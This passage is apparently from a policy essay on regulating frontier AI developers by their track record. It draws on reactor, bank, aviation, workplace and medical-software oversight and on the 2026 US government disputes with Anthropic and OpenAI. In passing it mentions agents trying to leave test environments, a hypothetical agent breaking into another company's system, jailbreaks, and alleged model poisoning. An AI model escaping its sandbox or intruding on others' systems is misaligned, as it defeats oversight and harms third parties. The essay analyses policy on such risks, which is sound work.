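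Together, the fine and the delay cost B about $1.1 billion. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a company could gain as much as $4 billion by rushing a release, so these penalties alone wouldn't have stopped B from doing so. The floor prevents this because no developer can legally release a model without outside confirmation. The strict tier only has to deter smaller shortcuts, such as careless internal use and late reports, which bring B much less.

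C's record matters less because C can't recall the weights it publishes. Officials have to test the model before C publishes it, assuming that users will remove its safeguards. If the tests show that the model would give substantial help with a biological weapon, C can't publish the weights, even if it has always been careful. If C publishes a model without the tests, officials can fine it and require their written approval for its next release, but the first model remains available.

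If C is a foreign company, the United States may be unable to fine or audit it. A registry like Hadfield's would still let the United States penalise American businesses that used C's model when it lacked a valid registration. C would lose those customers, so it would have a reason to submit to the tests if it wanted to sell in America. The registry would not give that reason to a developer that publishes its weights for free and doesn't need American customers.

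## How has supervision by record worked in other industries?

American regulators have long used companies' records to decide how closely to watch nuclear reactors, banks and workplaces, and they have tried related ideas with aircraft makers and medical software. The results are mixed. Records helped most where regulators collected data often, checked it themselves and decided in advance how they would respond. In several of the failures, officials already had evidence against a company but kept it in good standing.

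### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that supervises American reactors, adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Until then it had graded each reactor about once every two years, in four to seven broad categories. Under the new process it assesses 24 areas every three months, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. Seventeen are performance indicators, which are statistics reported by the plant's owner, and the other seven draw on NRC inspectors' findings. Each area gets a colour, from green (the best) through white and yellow to red.

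The colours place a reactor in one of the five columns of an "action matrix", and each column has a set response. A reactor in column 1 gets only the standard inspections. Reactors in columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional offices, and those in columns 4 and 5 get attention from its headquarters, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024) by Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power.

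A single poor rating is enough to move a reactor out of column 1. In a list of ratings from the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*, unit 2 of the Salem plant was in column 2 because of one white indicator from the second quarter of 2016, so it got an additional inspection. Unit 1 was in column 1 and got only the standard inspections. NRC guidance lets a regional office change a reactor's column as soon as inspectors have confirmed a finding worse than green, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

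The set response was probably the biggest improvement on the old system, under which the NRC put the worst performers on a watch list and did little except observe them. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on the list, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC's brochure *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016) calls the responses in the matrix "consistent, predictable, and understandable". Supervision by record can therefore be predictable for companies, despite the objection that it leaves them guessing.

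The system's best-known failure came early, in 2002, when a cavity turned up in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Cooling water had seeped through cracks in the metal and left boric acid, which ate into the steel. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons, reports that the discovery surprised the NRC and the industry, so two years of quarterly ratings hadn't warned them. Only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987.

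The industry and the NRC had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, they expected to notice a leak long before it did serious damage. An indicator can't detect a problem nobody thinks to measure. But some evidence did exist, and a task force concluded that the event was preventable. It blamed the owner for neglecting safety, and the NRC for failing to use known or available information when it assessed the reactor's performance.

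The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took years to trust the owner of the Davis-Besse plant again. It reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant and wasn't satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems.

### Banks

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sorted the banks it supervised by size and by rating. Regional banks, with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion, got lighter supervision than larger ones. Examiners rated each bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on six subjects, including its management and its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back). Among regional banks, a programme called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk moved examiners' time from banks that seemed low-risk to those that seemed high-risk.

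Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. The Federal Reserve then raised its threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Further changes in 2019 exempted the bank from some stress tests, a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure, and other requirements, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

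Silicon Valley Bank was growing extremely fast, but the hours supervisors spent on it fell between 2017 and 2019. Examiners rated the bank 2 overall in every year from 2017 to 2021 and gave its liquidity a 1.

The bank's parent company passed $100 billion in assets in February 2021. The Federal Reserve had to build a new supervisory team after that point instead of before it, partly because senior officials had worried that supervisors would impose the stricter requirements too early. By November 2021 the new team had found the company's liquidity management below standard. It also considered rating governance "deficient", but held back because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months before.

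Officials finally downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022. A deficient rating normally leads to an informal enforcement agreement, and officials were still drafting one when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In the bank's last rating, officials still scored its liquidity as a satisfactory 2.

Examiners had issued 54 findings of problems at Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. But the examiners were slow to turn these findings into a worse rating or a penalty. In interviews, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, as well as a reluctance to overturn a recent rating. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff also shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. *Material Loss Review of Silicon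 Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, similarly concludes that supervision didn't keep up with the bank's growth.

Sources disagree about how much the loosening of the rules mattered. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review lists it as one of four causes, along with the bank's management, supervisors who underestimated the bank's weaknesses, and supervisors who didn't get known weaknesses fixed quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledges that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, objects to blaming the 2018 reform and instead blames inflation and the central bank's tightening of financial conditions. The late downgrade was a separate failure. Officials hesitated to change the bank's rating, and stricter rules wouldn't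 have corrected that.

The speed of growth is the most worrying part of this case for frontier AI. The bank received its last good overall rating in May 2021 and was downgraded fifteen months later. In that time, a frontier developer can release several new models, each more capable than the one on which its good standing was based.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators let a trusted company do part of their work, which goes further than inspecting it less often. Under a programme mandated by Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated some of the certification of new aircraft to manufacturers such as Boeing, Good Morning America reported. Boeing employees acted as the FAA's authorised representatives while Boeing still paid them. This is a looser precedent than the reactor ratings because companies didn't earn the treatment through a published score, but it relied on the same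 belief that an established company needs less checking.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's majority staff blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff worked for the Democratic majority, which wanted to reform certification, so politics may have influenced their wording, but the individual cases are harder to dismiss.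 Business Jet Traveler reports that authorised representatives several times failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

The outside evaluators whom frontier developers have promised to admit could end up in the same position. An evaluator who works inside a company every day, and whose employer depends on that company's fees, may report a problem only to the company's managers. A legal duty to report serious concerns directly to the regulator would help.

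Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said of the 737 MAX that "it was compliant and not safe". A developer that follows a weak safety framework could also be compliant but unsafe. Congress was still examining the FAA's delegation programme five years after the second crash, when Cantwell opened a Senate hearing on it (Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*).

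### Workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). It has therefore tried to spend less time on good workplaces and to find the bad ones.

The Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which began in 1982, exempt sites with good records from routine inspections. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the requirements. A site needed an injury rate below its industry's average, a safety system in place for at least a year, and no wilful violations in the previous three years. Three to five reviewers spent about four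 days at the site before OSHA admitted it. The best sites then went three to five years between reviews, although OSHA still inspected them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

GAO found that sites could stay in the programme when they no longer deserved to. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 participating sites. OSHA let 17 of these sites keep their status until their next scheduled review, including one with three fatal incidents. Five more went on one-year conditional status, five withdrew voluntarily, and three were awaiting investigation results. Another site stayed in the top category after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

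The injury data were also poor. Reported injury rates differed from what OSHA had found on its visits at 35 per cent of the sites where GAO could compare them. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7 cases per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. In 2007, 12 per cent of sites had a three-year injury rate above their industry's average, and OSHA's national office wasn't checking whether its regions responded.

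OSHA was probably so lenient partly because it wanted the programme to grow. The national office gave each region an annual target for new sites, and the number of sites more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, to 2,174. Regional administrators could decide whether a site should stay after a death, but with targets to meet, they had little reason to expel any.

GAO's report did not show that the participating sites were dangerous. Its figures imply roughly one death a year per 100,000 workers at these sites, compared with four or five nationally. The comparison is crude because the mix of industries differs and GAO suspected that its list of deaths was incomplete. It also can't show whether the exemption made anyone safer, because OSHA picked sites that were already doing well. OSHA had never compared them with similar sites outside the programme, and the one evaluation it commissioned relied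 on a questionnaire that only 34 per cent of sites completed. Within three months of GAO's report, OSHA ordered regional officials to tighten their procedures (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

The evidence for directing inspectors towards bad sites is much better. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a programme in which OSHA chose some inspections at random, which let them isolate the inspections' effect. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

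Researchers used machine learning to predict where OSHA inspections would prevent the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. This is encouraging for supervision by record, because a regulator can predict how many injuries a workplace will have more easily than how it will respond to an inspection.

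A simple injury rate may be a worse guide. A post at the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, reports that when OSHA uses injury rates to choose which firms to inspect, it visits many that turn out to be fully compliant. It also misses firms that underreport their injuries or whose hazards haven't hurt anyone badly yet. The researchers behind the post suspected that other warning signs, such as financial trouble or violations of unrelated rules, would predict violations better, but they had not yet tested this.

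### Medical software

The closest precedent for judging a developer instead of its products is a pilot that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began in 2017. The agency wanted to see whether it could certify makers of medical software, so that a trusted company's products would need less review before sale. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how it appraised nine companies. Officials examined how each one developed software, handled defects and complaints, and protected its products against attack. They collected 250 possible measures of performance and sorted them into nine categories.

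The FDA tested whether these appraisals could replace part of a normal review by reconsidering applications it had already decided. It also put new applications through its usual procedure and compared the results with mock applications based on the appraisals. Reviewers could work with a plain statement that a company was certified, or with a full report. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, which made short summaries nearly useless. Readers of the published summaries of Illinois audits may have the same trouble.

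The pilot ended in September 2022 without a permanent scheme, mainly for legal reasons. The FDA had to fit the pilot into an existing procedure for new types of device, and few products from the nine companies qualified. Any special requirements the FDA set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. It couldn't compel participants to provide extra information, and the material they volunteered was hard to compare. According to RAPS's *FDA Acknowledges Shortcomings of Pre-Cert Pilot*, at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the necessary authority. The FDA eventually agreed that it would need a new law.

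New powers wouldn't have removed the need to review individual products. The FDA concluded that an appraisal of the company couldn't replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that product reviews were particularly valuable for new or high-risk products. It couldn't yet say for which low-risk products an appraisal alone would be enough. But it did think it could check a company's development process once and use the result for several products.

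A new frontier model is both novel and high-risk, so by the FDA's reasoning a developer's good record shouldn't excuse the model from tests. The record could still reduce repeated checks. Auditors who recently reviewed how developer A, the careful company in the earlier hypothetical, protects its model weights and handles incidents don't need to start from scratch for every release.

### Frequent events

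Supervision by record works better when the regulator has many events to count. The figures from Johnson and colleagues imply that an average workplace in their study would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years if it had not been inspected. The NRC gets up to 96 colour-coded ratings a year for each reactor. There are few frontier developers, and the public knows of only a handful of serious incidents at each.

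When incidents are few, luck can hide the difference between a good company and a bad one. Suppose again that A averages four incidents a year and B, the careless developer, averages ten, and that both notice and report all of them. B still has about a 30 per cent chance of having no more incidents than A in any quarter. Over a year the chance falls to about 7 per cent, but by then both companies may have replaced the models that caused the incidents.

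Regulators can partly avoid this problem by counting smaller events. These might include late repairs, unfinished tests and attempts by agents to leave a test environment. If A averages ten minor failures a quarter and B averages 25, B has less than a 1 per cent chance of looking at least as good as A in a single quarter. Such events are easy to count but, as at Davis-Besse, they may reveal little about a rare kind of failure that nobody expects.

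A regulator of frontier AI would also have an advantage that OSHA lacks, because it would have few companies to supervise. The Federal Reserve approved a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, though it had filled only 15 of the posts by December 2022. Teams of 20 for five frontier developers would need 100 people. A government that can afford 100 people has little need to save staff by watching A less.

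### Independent data

The regulator also needs data that the company can't influence. OSHA's exempt sites reported their own injury rates, and Boeing's employees decided what to tell the FAA. The NRC's approach is sounder because it combines the owners' statistics with its own inspectors' findings, and a poor result in either can put a reactor under stricter oversight.

Frontier AI is still closer to the exempt workplaces, since regulators mostly learn about developers' conduct from the developers themselves. Auditors could fix much of this problem by comparing a developer's reports with its logs. A large discrepancy should itself count against the developer, because it makes every other number it reports less reliable.

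Independent data is of little use if regulators don't act on it. The Federal Reserve had its own examiners' findings about Silicon Valley Bank, and the NRC already had information about leaks and corrosion that it could have used.

### A regulator that escalates

Officials have to be willing to downgrade a company that they recently praised. OSHA left this to officials' discretion, and most of the sites with deaths kept their status. Federal Reserve staff thought they needed more proof. The NRC's matrix makes waiting less tempting, because a white indicator leads to an extra inspection and nobody has to argue that the plant has become unsafe. The first step is also small, which makes it easier to take.

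A step like this would improve the scheme in the previous section. Developer B entered the strict tier in July, after its second serious violation. If its first, in March, had automatically triggered an extra inspection within a month, inspectors would have visited B before one of its agents broke into another company's system in May. They might have noticed its weak test environment.

Speed matters more for AI than for banks. Officials spent almost seven months on the agreement with Silicon Valley Bank without finishing it. In that time, an open-weight developer could match the AI model that had caused concern. A frontier regulator would need the power to impose temporary conditions within days and hear the developer's appeal afterwards. American regulators have very little of that power now, and the FDA's pilot shows that an agency can do little with a promising idea when its statute was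 written for something else.

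## Can a government single out a developer without favouritism?

A regulator that can impose conditions on one company within days can also use that power against a company it dislikes. American and European law both allow a government to treat one company more strictly than its rivals, but they limit why and how the government can do so. Anthropic tested several of the American limits in court in 2026, after the Defense Department labelled it a risk to national security.

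### Limits in American law

Federal agencies have to give reasons for their decisions. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A court can also set a decision aside if officials relied on factors that Congress didn't want them to consider, or if their explanation contradicts their own evidence. Agencies must also treat similar cases alike or explain the difference. If a regulator sends extra auditors to developer B after two late reports, it has to do the same to developer A after two equally late ones, or explain why it didn't.

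A company can also claim under the Constitution that officials singled it out as a "class of one". In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), an Illinois village demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of Grace Olech's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked other owners for only 15 feet. She blamed ill will over an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court let her sue, because officials may not intentionally treat someone differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Regulators can usually meet this standard. For example, B's habit of reporting incidents sixty days late is an obvious rational basis for watching it more closely. In a 2008 case the Court added that a speeding driver can't complain just because the officer stopped nobody else, so a regulator is probably largely free to choose which developer to inspect first.

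Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, which is a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. Kaspersky, a Russian company, used this rule to challenge a law that barred federal agencies from using its software, but the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the law in 2018. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected a challenge by Huawei, a Chinese company, to a similar ban on its equipment. Both courts thought the laws protected government systems and did not punish the companies. A law that forbade OpenAI by name to train models would be much harder to defend, since it would take away the company's main business and not just one customer. Lawmakers can largely avoid the problem if they define who is covered by a criterion that any developer could meet.

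Officials also may not punish a company for what it says. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views, and the Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. The state's new AI office is part of that department.

Finally, the government usually has to warn a company before it takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. Nine days later, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the duty in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials must notify the company, give it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing,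 unless they can show a particular need to act quickly.

### Limits in European law

Under the European Union's general principle of equal treatment, EU institutions may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. In Arcelor (2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and aluminium. The Court of Justice accepted that the industries were comparable but found the different treatment justified, because the chemical industry had so many plants that including them would have overloaded a new scheme, and aluminium makers emitted far less than steelmakers.

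The other main principle is proportionality. In Fedesa (1990), the Court upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It said that a measure must be suitable and necessary for its aim, that authorities must choose the least burdensome of the suitable measures, and that the burden must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court gives legislators wide discretion under this test. It can review a fine on a single AI developer much more closely, because the AI Act lets it cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must also give the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer respond.

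These principles probably allow the Commission to ask more questions of companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice, since it knows less about their precautions. The justification would weaken if a company refused to sign but sent the Commission equally detailed documents.

### The interventions over Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the US government intervened over frontier models twice within five weeks, both times because of fears about cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. The first case concerned Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* traces it to a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. The government responded with export controls, which led to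 the restriction on foreign nationals that made Anthropic withdraw both models for everyone.

Export controls are an odd tool for this purpose, but they are fast and hard to challenge. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if it happens inside the United States. If officials relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as seems likely, most of the usual rules on agency procedure and judicial review didn't apply, though Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim.

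Axios reports that government and industry had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute thought a common standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. A Biden administration order had required developers to share safety test results, including those on jailbreaks, with the government, but President Trump scrapped that requirement.

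The second case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had a vaguer legal basis. OpenAI negotiated with the government before releasing the model widely. The administration described its cybersecurity order as voluntary, and Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. Afterwards the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. If so, OpenAI had no decision to challenge in court.

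Both episodes ended before August with the government's go-ahead and a wide release, so neither delay can have lasted much more than two months. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the process "very productive", but he has good reason to be polite because OpenAI will need the government's goodwill for its next model.

The government intervened with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence against favouritism. However, it imposed a legal restriction on Anthropic and negotiated with OpenAI. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as Anthropic's models already being in use when OpenAI's was not yet widely available. But outsiders can't check whether the government treated similar cases alike unless they know its criteria. Even ARI, which wants strong federal powers, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

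### The dispute over supply-chain risk

The Defense Department's conflict with Anthropic is much better documented, because the government had to defend itself in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the conflict began. Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted this for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

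On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its model without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban.

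The formal designation followed on 3 March. The department's whole analysis was a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo, although the department's regulations assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary. He said Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. The government then dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. A day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

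Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, and thought the possible financial harm to one company was relatively contained. They upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains their reasoning.

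| Issue | California court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, which doesn't describe Anthropic | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product, which covers the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude |
| Did officials consider milder measures? | No, they only repeated the words of the statute | A "clean break" was reasonable |
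| Did Anthropic have a right to reply first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, because of the need to act quickly |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are partly compatible because they apply statutes with different wording. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute she applied, and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The court held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under the statute it was applying.

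But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and there is good evidence for each view. Hegseth's threat of 24 February depended on whether Anthropic accepted the contract, and he made it before Amodei's public refusal. The department had also kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Both facts support the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and both announcements attacked the company's ideology. Officials who cared only about the contract had no need to write this. The contract dispute probably explains why the department wanted to drop Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the punishment extended to agencies and companies with no military role.

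Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is real, and Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. The dispute was about the further actions the department took.

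The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect many other suppliers. National Law Review points out that an ordinary software company could count as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Dissenting Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), fears that criticism of the government alone might be enough for a designation.

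In mid-November the D.C. Circuit's ruling was still in force, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The department could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies could use it. Congress might change the law first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post by someone who attended the July hearing, reports that a defence bill would stop the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

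### Abuse of power or missing criteria?

One reading of these episodes, which the supply-chain dispute supports, is that officials will abuse any power over single companies. Michael's memo relied largely on whether the department could trust Anthropic, and a regulator with discretion to reward "responsible" developers would make much the same judgment. Anthropic lost its standing because it was stricter about the use of its model than its customer wanted. Under a vague standard, a government could penalise a developer for caution as easily as for carelessness.

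The other reading is that the fault is acting without published criteria, and that a statute would fix this. This fits the summer interventions better, because officials had no agreed measure of a dangerous jailbreak. They improvised, and companies couldn't tell in advance what would satisfy them.

A statute alone is not enough to prevent favouritism, though, since Hegseth acted under two. The one Lin reviewed required him to find in writing that no milder measure was available and to explain to Congress the alternatives he had considered. His finding repeated the statute's wording, and his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. The statute's precise definition still helped Anthropic, because Lin could compare the company's behaviour with the word "adversary" and find that it did not fit. The broader word "manipulate" in the other statute gave Anthropic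 much less protection. So criteria do restrain officials if they are narrow and a court enforces them.

A uniform rule wouldn't have avoided the problem either. Neither statute names Anthropic, and the second applies to "any person". Officials singled the company out by applying a general power to it, and they have to single out a developer whenever they stop one dangerous model. A legislature that lets officials order emergency halts therefore needs safeguards against favouritism, even if it gives every developer identical duties.

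Rules based on a developer's record can be safer than general emergency powers in this respect. Suppose B criticises the regulator in the press and then enters the earlier scheme's strict tier because of two serious violations. If B claims retaliation, the regulator must show it would have done the same without the criticism. That is easy if the rule is automatic and the regulator has applied it to others. If A criticises the regulator but has no violations, officials have no grounds for moving it to the strict tier. They could still look harder for violations at A than at B, so a random draw or an outside auditor should decide which test logs to check.

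### Safeguards

The criteria for restricting a developer should describe facts that the developer can check before officials act. For jailbreaks, a rule could allow restrictions if independent testers get specified help with a cyberattack in more than a set share of attempts. The regulator could publish the threshold and keep the prompts secret. It should not consider a company's attitude, statements to the press or opinions on policy.

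Officials should also finish the factual record before they announce a decision, which takes technical staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, has a budget of $15 million but needs $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Axios. Without enough testers of its own, a government has to rely on warnings from companies such as Amazon, which may have a commercial interest, instead of treating a competitor's warning as a good reason to run its own test.

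Giving a company notice and a chance to reply makes decisions more accurate as well as fairer. If Michael had shown Anthropic his memo, the company could have replied within a day or two and corrected the claim about disabling its model. For ordinary measures, such as extra audits, the regulator can wait a week or two for a reply. In a real emergency, it can act first and hear the company within days. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim of an emergency because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, the Iran war began within days of the dispute. But the department had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched suppliers, which makes that claim less convincing. A statute should require officials to state in writing why the matter is urgent.

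Restrictions should expire unless officials renew them with new evidence. The California designation had no end date, even though the risk it described depended on software that Anthropic regularly replaces.

The person who decides shouldn't have a stake in the outcome. Michael was trying to get better terms from the company whose risk he assessed. A purchasing department should therefore leave the assessment to another body that doesn't depend on fees from the developer's rivals. Political interests are harder to remove because the president appoints the heads of federal departments, and this makes review by a judge more important.

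But courts can be slow. Lin issued her first order 17 days after the lawsuit began. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to reject Anthropic's emergency request, and did not rule on the designation until almost seven months after it was made. A frontier model may be out of date by then, so a developer can win its case and still lose most of the model's value.

### Two routes to an emergency halt

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts explains. This would prevent most of what went wrong in the supply-chain dispute. An official couldn't halt a model with a social media post, and the government would have to present its evidence before the restriction began.

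The arrangement favours developers over officials. The government carries the burden of proof, and the model stays available until the judge acts. A jailbreak of uncertain severity would rarely amount to the near-term catastrophe that the bill requires. Among developers, the arrangement would help B more than A, because A's precautions make a request for a halt less likely. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the bill after the events of 2026, although the bill wouldn't necessarily have saved its defence business, because it covers suspending a model and not a customer's decision to stop buying one.

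ARI's blueprint would let named senior officials issue an order that takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court reviewed the case on a fast schedule, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal.

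This costs a developer more when officials are wrong. If a new model brings in $500 million a month, as in the earlier invented example, a mistaken 72-hour halt costs about $50 million. Officials could also threaten repeated halts to pressure a company they disliked, so the statute should forbid a second order based on the same evidence. But the loss from a three-day halt is small compared with the harm if officials are right and have to wait weeks for a judge.

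The difference matters most for C, which can't recall its open weights. If C is about to publish a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, officials need to be able to stop the release immediately and then justify the order to a judge within 72 hours. A and B can withdraw their models, so for them the law could require a judge's approval first in all but the most urgent cases.

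## Does the argument over differentiated rules only delay action?

Strict tiers, emergency halts and the safeguards around them all need a statute, and at the start of December 2026 Congress hadn't passed one. Some people blame the argument over which developers should get which rules. They may mean any of three things:

- The evidence claim is that lawmakers can't sort developers by risk without evidence that nobody has yet, so insisting on sorting postpones every rule.
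- The uniformity claim is that insisting on identical rules for all rivals, in every state and in China, postpones them too.
- The catch-up claim is that rules for the leaders alone delay a danger by only a few months, because followers soon build models that are just as capable.

These claims support different policies. If the evidence claim is right, lawmakers should start with a simple rule. The uniformity claim is a reason to let one state or country go first. The catch-up claim is a reason either to cover more developers or, for opponents of regulation, to cover none.

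### The evidence dilemma

Opponents of regulation often say that there isn't yet enough evidence to justify it. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, attributes this view to critics of AI safety, along with the claim that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published an article titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

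Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s made similar demands, which made action seem less urgent and protected their business. Casper and his co-authors value evidence but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study in advance. They want the first rules to produce evidence, for example through model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

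The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while AI developers have repeatedly said that their most advanced systems may pose catastrophic risks, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. But in both cases the companies hold most of the data, so a government that waits for evidence depends largely on the companies to provide it.

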